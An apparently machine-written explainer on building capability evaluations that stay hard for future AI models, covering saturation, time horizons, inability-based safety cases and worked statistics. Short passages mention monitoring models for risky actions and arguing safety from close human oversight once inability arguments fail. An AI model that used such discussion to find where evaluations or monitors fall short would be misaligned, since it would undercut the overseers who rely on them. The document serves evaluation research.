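# Designing AI capability evaluations that stay difficult for future models

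## What a capability evaluation measures, and what a ceiling does to it

A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, such as whether it can find a security hole in a program or carry a piece of machine-learning research through to a working result. Evaluators give the system a set of problems, let it work on them under stated conditions, grade the results and report a score. Finding out whether the system would do these things unprompted requires other tests.

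Companies use the results of capability evaluations to decide how to release their models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A set of problems can support such decisions only while it includes some that the best models fail. Many sets no longer do. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks had lost much of their ability to distinguish between the top models.

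### The parts of an evaluation

The difference between a "benchmark" and an "evaluation" matters mainly when someone has to explain a surprising score, and people often use the terms interchangeably. In a 2025 request for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, defined a benchmark (or suite) as a standardised set of tasks for repeated use, which need not be public. It defined an evaluation as the whole process of measuring, including the tasks, the test conditions, the grading and how evaluators report the result.

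Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a case in which a benchmark score greatly understated what a model could do. The company's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and less restrictive software around it, the same model scored 95%.

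A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success. Some tasks are just a question with an answer, but those that matter most for safety tend to resemble jobs, with files to read, commands to run and many steps to complete. Evaluators use these longer tasks to test agents, which are AI systems that can pursue complex goals with limited supervision. A language model only produces text, so to act it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), software that gives the model tools and memory, runs its commands, returns the results and repeats the loop until the job is done or the budget runs out. An agent's score therefore always reflects both the model and the harness.

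The budget is usually a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and produce in one attempt. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through the harness, the instructions and the budget. Evaluators also repeat each task several times because a model's output varies. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether each attempt succeeded. In Anthropic's example of an agent that books flights, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database rather than rely on the agent's claim that it made the booking.

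### Human baselines, time horizons and thresholds

A score of 60 out of 100 means little without a comparison. A human baseline provides one by measuring how well skilled people do on the same tasks, or how long they take. OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates to answer GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and they scored 69.7%.

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, instead measures how long tasks take people. For most of its tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the work with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR then averages the times of those who succeeded. These people are new to the task, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need in a familiar setting.

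A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR would expect it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The figure comes from a curve fitted to the model's results on over a hundred tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long a model can work unattended, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

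A model that succeeds half the time on tasks at its horizon may still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly about software, and a model's horizon in other kinds of work may be very different.

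In governance, a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator has said that extra safeguards apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies and puts thresholds first among the elements it compares. For example, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, attaches to each threshold one required level of deployment safeguards and one of security. Both must be in place before a model reaches the threshold. G42 must restrict the model's deployment if it cannot meet the deployment level, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot meet the security level.

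All of this assumes that someone can tell which side of the line a model is on, by showing either that it has a capability (ruling it in) or that it lacks it (ruling it out).

### Ceiling, floor and headroom

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, each worth one point. The easiest takes a skilled person a minute and the hardest two hours. Three successive models score 40, 93 and 95. A reader would naturally conclude that capability rose sharply between the first two models and then barely improved.

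Suppose the first model could handle tasks of up to ten minutes, the second up to an hour and a half, and the third up to thirteen and a half hours, a ninefold improvement each time. The test has no tasks longer than two hours, so the third model could gain only seven more points than the second. It gained two and lost the other five to careless mistakes. It could also have scored 95 if it had barely improved on the second model, and we can't tell from the three scores which of these happened.

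Chance makes the scores even harder to interpret. If we treat the 100 tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, a score *s* (written as a fraction) on *n* tasks has a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). This is about 2.6 points for a score of 93 and 2.2 points for 95. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 3.4 points, so chance alone could easily produce a two-point gap. By the usual 95% standard, the third model would have needed to score 99 to count as clearly better than the second.

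The ceiling of a test is the highest score it can give, and the floor is the lowest. Scores at either end don't show differences in ability, so three older models that score 0, 0 and 1 might also differ a great deal. Headroom is the range of difficulty in an evaluation above what the best current model can do. In the example, it runs from ten minutes to two hours when the first model appears, from an hour and a half to two hours with the second, and is gone with the third. Headroom is different from the number of points still missing. The third model misses five points because of slips on work within its reach, and a stronger model could gain those points without the score showing how much stronger it was.

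Faulty tasks lower the ceiling without anyone noticing. If four of the 100 tasks have wrong answer keys, an honest, perfect solver would score 96, which is the test's effective ceiling. Clearly beating the second model takes a score of 99, so no honest solver could do it.

An evaluation is saturated when top models score near the ceiling and evaluators can no longer tell them apart. Anthropic warns that near saturation, a large gain in capability shows up as a small gain in score. It cites Qodo, a code-review start-up that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-shot coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer and more complex work. Qodo had to build a new evaluation to see those gains.

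If the three models had scored 38, 40 and 41, evaluators could not have told them apart either, but more than half of the test would have remained unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. It may reflect a limit that current models share, noise, or a test too coarse to detect real differences, and a new kind of model may end it.

A model can pass the human baseline on a test that still separates strong models well. On GPQA Diamond, for example, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%, well above the human experts' 69.7%, while Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had averaged 56% when the research organisation Epoch AI tested it.

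### Comparing models and bounding them

Benchmarks developed as a way to compare models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes the traditional form, in which researchers reuse a fixed set of test items, reduce performance to a single number and rank the models on a leaderboard. The top entry counts as the state of the art. For comparing models, the scores need no meaning outside the ranking, as long as better models score higher.

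A standard definition describes a benchmark as a shared framework that a research community takes up to compare methods. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) revises it to refer instead to users who consume the benchmark "to inform their decision making". For safety decisions, such as whether to release a model, the most important information is usually a bound on what the model can do. Open Philanthropy has described this as a goal for the field, saying that capability evaluations should establish reliable upper bounds on what agents can do within the available budget.

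When models score near a test's ceiling, the test becomes less useful both for comparing them and for setting an upper bound on what they can do. Two models may tie despite a large difference in ability, though a developer choosing between them for a product can still try both on its own work. Losing the upper bound is more serious. If a model scores 40 on the invented test after a serious effort at elicitation, evaluators can see where its ability runs out and have some grounds for saying that it can't do two-hour tasks. If it scores 95, they know only that it can do at least this much. If the threshold of concern is week-long tasks, they no longer have evidence that the model falls short of it, but the score isn't evidence that the model has crossed it either.

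Stagnating scores do much less damage to a safety evaluation than to a leaderboard. If three models all score around 40, the test is useless for ranking them, but it can still be a good safety test. All three failed the harder tasks, so the upper bound on each model's capability holds as long as those failures are genuine.

### When a full score is good news

A score of 95 on a saturated test is good news if the test is valid and models have mastered the task, but bad news if they haven't and the test can no longer measure their improvement.

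An evaluation is valid to the extent that its score supports the claim people want to make with it. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, starts from the observation that hardly anyone cares about the particular items on a test. A report that a model answered 430 of 500 questions is interesting because readers expect the result to hold beyond those 500. If it does, and the score is near the top, the task can be considered solved, as Akhtar and colleagues note in a footnote. For a dangerous task, that result would be alarming but conclusive, and a developer could act on it.

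A test that a model has mastered can still be useful. Anthropic moves tasks that its agents pass reliably into a regression suite, which it runs after every change to make sure that nothing has broken. It wants scores on this suite to be near 100%.

METR's suite is a case of the other kind. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called its newly enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated" and said that tracking stronger models would require longer ones. By May 2026, METR's results page carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The models had reached the limit of what these tasks could measure, and how far past it they could go was unknown. This does not show that they had mastered software engineering. METR points out that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which draws on prior context and on dealings with other people, and that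 agents do worse when the work is messier or when graders judge it as a whole.

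## Why safety decisions need tasks beyond the best current model

A company that wants to release a model without extra safeguards usually has to show that the model could not do serious harm even if someone asked it to. Researchers call this an inability argument, which is one kind of safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe). According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), safety cases often rely on the premises that a model that doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before the capability itself appears. Neither premise helps once a model passes every test, because the model has then shown every capability the tests cover and the precursors have already appeared.

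### How failing a test can rule out a danger

Suppose the danger is that a model could break into well-defended computer networks on its own, and its developer tests it by asking it to find the security flaws in a medium-sized program. If the model fails, the developer can argue as follows:

1. Breaking into such a network requires a certain level of ability, X, at finding unknown flaws in software.
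2. Finding the flaws in the test program requires no more than X.
3. The model failed to find them, although the evaluators did all they could to get its best performance.
4. Therefore the model lacks X and can't break into the network.

If the model finds the flaws, the argument no longer holds, because it depends on the model missing them. But the developer can't conclude that the model is dangerous either, since the test may require far less than X.

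To rule out a danger, evaluators choose a test slightly easier than the dangerous act, so that a model capable of the act would almost certainly pass. Improving models therefore pass the test some time before they can perform the act. To show that a model can perform the act, evaluators need a test that is at least as hard. A single test could serve both purposes only if it were exactly as hard as the act, and nobody knows the act's difficulty that precisely.

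A model's failure on a test can also mislead. The danger may not require the skill being tested, since an attacker can sometimes get into a network with a stolen password. The test may also require something that the danger doesn't. An overly strict answer format can make a model look less capable than it is, as Black, Arbeid and colleagues warn in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, their rules for evaluations submitted to the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

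A model may also score low because the evaluators didn't try hard enough to elicit its abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), describes cybersecurity tests that Meta used to rule out dangerous capabilities. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta's reason for reaching that conclusion was wrong.

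### How much a result should change the estimate

Real tests are less clear-cut than the four-line argument. Some dangerous models fail through bad luck, and some harmless ones pass because the test happens to suit them. So it's better to ask how much a result should change the probability that a model is dangerous.

Suppose evaluators start with a 20% probability. They have a well-placed test, which 90% of dangerous models pass and 10% of other models pass. If the model fails, Bayes' rule gives

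P(dangerous | fail) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 3%.

The same calculation for a saturated test and for one that is far too hard gives very different results:

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Other models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well placed | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Saturated | 99% | 95% | 21% | 5% |
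| Too hard | 5% | 0% | 100% | 19% |

On the saturated test, a pass only moves the estimate from 20% to 21%, so the evaluators learn almost nothing. A failure would be informative, but only about 4% of models would fail. On the test that is too hard, a pass would show that the model is dangerous, but 95% of dangerous models fail it, so a failure only lowers the estimate to 19%.

Running both of these tests doesn't help. If a model passes the saturated one and fails the one that is too hard, the probability stays at 20% (assuming luck on one test doesn't affect luck on the other). A suite can cover a wide range of difficulty and still be useless if it has no tasks near the threshold.

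Tasks above the threshold become useful once a model passes the well-placed test and the estimated probability that it is dangerous is 69%. Suppose evaluators then set a harder task that 60% of dangerous models and 1% of other models can do. A pass raises the probability to 99%, while a failure lowers it only to 48%. Tasks above the threshold are therefore mainly useful for confirming a danger, while tasks around it are mainly useful for ruling one out. Since nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, a suite needs tasks at a range of difficulties around and above it.

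After a model fails, the estimated chance that it is dangerous also depends on the evaluators' starting estimate and on how much effort they put into elicitation. If they start at 50% because the previous model came close to the threshold, a failure on the well-placed test lowers the estimate to 10%, rather than to 3%. If poor elicitation means that only half of dangerous models pass, a failure lowers the original 20% estimate only to 12%.

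These pass rates are invented. To measure real ones, evaluators would need a set of models they know to be dangerous. They don't have one, so in practice they rely on judgement about how hard the test is compared with the threat.

### OpenAI's o3 and the missing explanation

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that developers often leave out this judgement. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3, covering knowledge and troubleshooting. It described one as "reaching saturation", and on the other three the model matched or substantially beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp of" being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Stein-Perlman objects that the company never explained how it got from the scores to this conclusion or what results would have led it to a different one.

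The conclusion that o3 fell short could still have been right. Passing those tests did not show that o3 was dangerous, because someone who can answer an expert's questions about viruses can't necessarily guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. But it removed the evidence that o3 was not dangerous, so defending the conclusion required some other test that o3 had failed. Given the published results, it would have been easier to defend saying that we can't tell whether o3 fell short.

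Stein-Perlman finds similar gaps in Google DeepMind's evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company backed its claim about the model with results from six multiple-choice biology tests but gave no human scores for comparison. On cybersecurity, the model scored low enough to suggest that it was safe, but the company didn't say what score would have caused concern.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 researchers

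Anthropic was much more open about the problem when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its safety policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches when it can fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had built a set of machine-learning research tasks to rule this out and set a pass mark for most of them. The tasks were "early proxies" for the threshold, so they were easier than the job itself.

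In one task, the model must make a kernel, a small piece of performance-critical code, run faster. Anthropic estimates that a 4-fold speed-up takes an expert about an hour, a 200-fold one about 8 hours and a 300-fold one about 40 hours. The pass mark was 100-fold. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with Anthropic's standard harness and 427-fold with an experimental one. It also passed most of the other tasks in the suite, though not the hardest version of a forecasting problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concluded that most of the automated tests had saturated and were no longer useful for ruling out that a model had reached the threshold, and Anthropic planned to stop using them.

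The model narrowly failed one test. It solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour, and the pass mark was 22.5. The test was for a lower threshold, so on paper the failure also ruled out the higher one. Anthropic didn't rely on it, which seems right, because when a model beats most of a harder suite and misses an easier test by about one problem, something other than a lack of ability may be holding it back.

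The decision rested mainly on a survey instead. Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its harness and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic published the result that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It had not decided in advance what survey result would rule out the model having met it.

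The staff's reasons were that the model struggled to manage itself through week-long tasks with the usual ambiguity, revise its plans when it learned something new, and weigh the organisation's priorities. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job. The automated tasks were self-contained problems with clear measures of success, so they could hardly have tested for these weaknesses.

METR examined the survey when it reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had based on the same evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with it:

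- The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so even a unanimous "unlikely" was compatible with a substantial chance that the model was close to the threshold.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk.
- The title and opening line told staff that the survey was about ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question sat under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see".
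- One of the five people whom Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 rather than 16.

METR also questioned whether a model must be able to fully replace a researcher, the ability Anthropic was trying to rule out, before it becomes dangerous. AI progress could still speed up enormously if people only chose the direction and AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results.

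METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from this model automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. That record of use is good evidence, but it exists only after release, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release a model.

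Anthropic concluded that this model was below the threshold, but called the case for that conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model". It therefore wrote the report on sabotage risks that its policy required for models above the threshold. Writing the report limits the damage if the survey was wrong.

In biology, Anthropic still had a hard test. People wrote virology protocols with a model's help, and the company counted critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to make a protocol unworkable. If participants had averaged 1.8 failures or fewer, Anthropic could no longer have ruled out its next biological threshold on this test. Those using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The model had crossed the rule-out mark on all six of Anthropic's short computational biology tasks, so without the harder trial the company would have had much less evidence. Even with it, Anthropic said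 the result was less clear than it would like, partly because of its limited understanding of what real attackers can do.

### GPT-6 Astra and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI faced the same problem with cybersecurity six months later, and this time it did not claim that the model was below the threshold. Its highest cyber threshold at issue, called Critical, covers a model that can do either of the following without human help: find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

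On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model still in development. The announcement cited early test results and expert assessments but gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it acted as an agent.

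Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the threshold. The evidence came from progressively harder tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models develop attacks from known flaws. The benchmark could therefore not measure any further improvement, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training. So it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, and it also discovered and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

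Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser, opening a single file let the attack run commands on the underlying computer. This test is close to the wording of the threshold, so success could show that the model has the capability, which a perfect score on ExploitBench could not.

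"Cannot rule out" is an honest answer, but as long as it stands, a developer without harder tests must either take burdensome precautions that may be unnecessary or go without precautions that may be essential. OpenAI could settle the question in under a month because it had experts and hard targets available.

Once a developer concludes that a model has a dangerous capability, it needs a different kind of safety case. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted a prediction by the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". The article said developers would instead have to show that a model can't do dangerous things while people are watching it closely. OpenAI made this kind of argument for GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the model's release on 3 September, said the company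 had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

### How hard the tasks should be

Organisations that fund or collect evaluations have specified how hard they should be. In its 2023 call for benchmarks, Open Philanthropy wanted the hardest tasks to take a typical expert at least a few hours. By early 2025 the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted tasks that challenge world-class experts and take days or longer. It also wanted strong scores to be unambiguous evidence of serious risk, and suites to include the most difficult tasks that a given threat requires. One reason it gave was that OpenAI's o3 had reached 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which the best models had scored under 2% at launch. Both calls have closed.

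A task-length standard set in hours or days goes out of date as models improve. METR's measurements are already unreliable above 16 hours, or two working days, so a new suite of two-day software tasks might have little headroom from the start.

Black and colleagues' undated standard instead focuses on how long an evaluation should last. It recommends that an evaluation be challenging for current models but theoretically possible, with some confidence that it won't saturate within 12 to 24 months, which requires forecasting how fast models will improve. Ideally, the evaluation would also have adjustable difficulty or several difficulty levels. The standard requires only that developers show that a model or a person can complete at least one example, or one from each category if the evaluation has several.

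A task that stays difficult for years may be too hard to show when models become dangerous. If models are likely to cross a danger threshold in six months, a task that will still be hard in two years is probably well above that threshold, so dangerous models would fail it too. Evaluators need such tasks for later models, but they also need some that will saturate sooner.

A problem can take an expert a week and still have nothing to do with any threat. Coefficient Giving therefore asks for construct validity, meaning that high scores should go with strong real-world performance and low scores with weak performance. It prefers tests of attacking computer systems to tests of general programming, and prefers attack tests that focus on the steps that hold attackers back. A test can rule out a danger without resembling real-world work so closely, because it only has to measure an ability the danger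 requires. The resemblance must be much closer to show that a model is dangerous. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 produced what Anthropic considers more than a week of expert work on the kernel task, but the staff who used the model still thought it couldn't do a junior colleague's job.

Very hard tests can also fail to give any warning. If every task is as hard as a real attack, models may score zero for years and then pass several at once, when it's too late to prepare. Open Philanthropy said in its 2023 call that several benchmarks had gone quickly from under 10% to over 50%, and that it wasn't sure how to prevent such jumps. Its suggestions included partial credit and a range of tasks, from changing one feature in a small program to reorganising a large one.

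A drawback of scores that rise gradually is that people can get used to them. Anthropic uses a set of unusual biology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a sample of them, and successive Claude models have scored about 49%, 52% and 60% on the set. Anthropic doesn't know what score would indicate danger, and it doesn't treat the questions as strong evidence for ruling anything out. It warns of a "frog-boiling effect", in which small increases hide the crossing of an important threshold. Tasks that range in difficulty give early warning only if someone decides beforehand which results should trigger action.

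One objection to hard public tests is that they may speed up the capabilities they measure, because difficult tasks with automatic grading are also convenient for training models. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, though it did not train specifically for the harder ARC-AGI-2. Open Philanthropy considered this objection before its 2023 call and judged, without measurements, that the risk was real but smaller than the benefit of helping researchers and policymakers agree on what was coming.

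Publishing hard tasks is easier to justify for some subjects than for others. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build hard programming tasks for training, so one more public suite probably adds little to what models can do. They have much less reason to collect expert virology tasks, so publishing those could improve models more and could also help people who want to misuse virology. Keeping the tasks private avoids most of this risk, but outsiders then can't check whether the tasks are fair or the answers correct. Coefficient Giving asks benchmark developers to keep a representative set of tasks private and compare how models perform on the private and public sets. A large gap would suggest that models had learned the public tasks themselves, but a small gap wouldn't show that publication had done no harm, since training on the public tasks could improve performance on both sets.

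## Measuring how much headroom is left and how long it will last

Hard tasks take a long time to write, so evaluators need some warning before their current ones become too easy. They can check how close together the best models' scores are and estimate how soon stronger models will solve the hardest tasks in the suite. Both calculations are short, but changing a single uncertain number can completely change the result of either one.

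### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure bunching with a saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the top models become harder to tell apart. It compares the best model with the fifth best, because most of the leaderboards they studied covered only five to seven recent strong models. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the standard error of each score with the usual formula, √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), but use an "effective" number of questions as *n*.
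2. Divide the gap between the two scores by the standard error of that gap, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Call the result *R*.
3. The index is exp(−*R*²).

If the first and fifth models tie, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. The paper labels an index below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

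The value of *n* is uncertain. By default, the paper uses the square root of the actual number of questions, so a test with 400 questions counts as having 20. Suppose the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth scores 88%. The standard error of the gap is then about 9.5 points, *R* is 0.42 and the index is 0.84, which is high. If all 400 questions count, the same scores give a standard error of 2.1 points, an *R* of 1.89 and an index of 0.03, which is low.

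Neither label describes this test well. By the usual 95% standard, two scores differ clearly when the gap between them is at least 1.96 standard errors. Even with all 400 questions, the gap between the best model and the fifth is just under that. An index based on the full question count has to drop to about 0.02 before the difference meets the standard, so across most of the "low" range, evaluators still can't tell the two models apart.

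Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root of the question count because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With full counts, the largest benchmarks would look unsaturated even if the top scores were very close. The full count also accounts only for luck in which questions a test includes. Faulty answer keys and differences between harnesses add errors that more questions won't remove. The square root doesn't estimate those errors either, so any particular label based on it is hard to defend.

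When the researchers switched from the square root to the full count, the ranking of their 60 benchmarks barely changed (the correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label. They report that most moved to a neighbouring one. Their appendix works through five examples, and applying the full count to those gives larger moves:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth model | Published index | Index with the full count | Gap in standard errors, full count |
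|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 | 8.7 |

LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, goes from high saturation to very low. MATH-500 goes from very high to low, although its first and fifth models still can't be separated at the ordinary 95% standard. LiveBench is the only other suite where this is true. The index is therefore useful for ranking suites, or for following one suite over time with the same settings. The gap in standard errors is a safer guide to whether two models really differ.

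The index also doesn't reflect how high the scores are. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench has the highest index of the five, but its top models score only about 79%, which suggests stagnation. Evaluators need to read the index alongside the top score and the test's effective ceiling.

### Which benchmarks saturate

The researchers took most of the 60 benchmarks from 61 model reports that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba had published between January 2022 and November 2025, keeping text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports. They added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. A team of 23 people recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, its answer format and how its creators had collected the questions.

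Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. This count depends on the square-root rule. Using the full number of questions instead would remove at least MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench and could not add any benchmarks, so the count would be at most 27.

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. This trend was not statistically significant in the raw data, but age mattered more consistently in a regression that considered all the properties together. The researchers suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a test that stays the same, though they acknowledge that their data can't show the cause. Popularity added little once they had accounted for age.

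The number of questions was the other consistent factor, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly built into the index, because its formula gives a lower value to the test with more questions when two tests have the same scores. Using more questions is still good advice because it makes small differences easier to detect, but it doesn't necessarily add headroom. A thousand more questions that every top model can answer would improve the index without making the test any harder.

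Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The researchers cite ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, as an example that had stayed unsaturated for years. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has since reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the Anthropic model scored 97.5% on the original version. Experts can probably write questions that last longer, but this study can't establish how much longer, because the groups it compared also differed considerably in age.

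Keeping the questions private made no visible difference to saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. Even if private tests saturated half as often as the rest, at a rate of about 24%, two or more in a sample of four would be saturated about a quarter of the time. Private test sets also protect only against models learning the answers, so a model that has become better at the task will still saturate them.

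The researchers also found no reliable benefit from open-ended answers over multiple choice, or from varied questions over ones built from a template. Tests in several languages were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months newer on average. These results don't rule out small effects, especially in a sample of 60, but they suggest that changing a test's format is a poor substitute for making its tasks harder.

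### A formula for the time left

Time horizons give a way to estimate how long a suite will last. If the best model's horizon is *H* hours and doubles every *D* months, and the longest usable task in the suite takes a skilled person *L* hours, then

months left = *D* × log₂(*L*/*H*).

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the longest task's length divided by the model's time horizon. With a 12-hour horizon, a longest task of 32 hours and a doubling time of four months, 1.4 doublings remain, so the suite has about six months left.

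By the same formula, a suite needs tasks of length *H* × 2^(*m*/*D*) to last *m* months. With a 12-hour horizon, meeting Black and colleagues' target of 12 to 24 months would take tasks of 96 to 768 hours, or two and a half to 19 working weeks. Tasks must be eight times as long for the suite to last two years instead of one.

In the first example, METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. If the horizon was 5.3 hours, 32-hour tasks would have stayed difficult for more than ten months, but if it was 66 hours, models had already passed them four months earlier.

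It's also easy to overestimate *L*. A task is usable only if its grading works, someone knows how long it takes a person, and the suite has enough others of similar length. Cotra notes that METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones and had more often guessed the human times for the long ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that this makes a model's level hard to measure. METR needs to give the model some tasks it can do and some it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. If we take METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements as *L*, the formula gives less than two months from February, and adding a few 32-hour tasks would not have changed that.

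A suite stops being useful for ruling out a danger even earlier. When the horizon reaches *L*, the model already succeeds at half of the longest tasks, which is a poor basis for saying that it can't do them. If evaluators instead require it to fail 80% of the time, they need tasks as long as its 20% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 20% of the time. METR fits a symmetrical S-shaped curve to success against the logarithm of task length, so if a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, its 20% horizon is four times its 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, evaluators would need 48-hour tasks, so a suite that stops at 32 hours is already too easy. METR has found very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, which suggests that evaluators can use the same doubling time for either.

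### How the doubling time changes the answer

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The report puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase every year.

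If a working week is 40 hours, 32-hour tasks no longer provide any headroom. The formula gives minus one month, which means that at this rate models passed 32 hours about a month before they reached 40.

How long a new suite must be depends mostly on which doubling time turns out to be right. METR's original paper on time horizons, by Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the figure since 2024 at 89 days. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, these rates give very different requirements:

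| Doubling time | Time until models reach month-long tasks (167 hours) | Task length needed to last 12 months | Task length needed to last 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 130 hours | 430 hours |
| 4 months | 8 months | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
| 3.6 months | 7 months | 400 hours | 4,060 hours |
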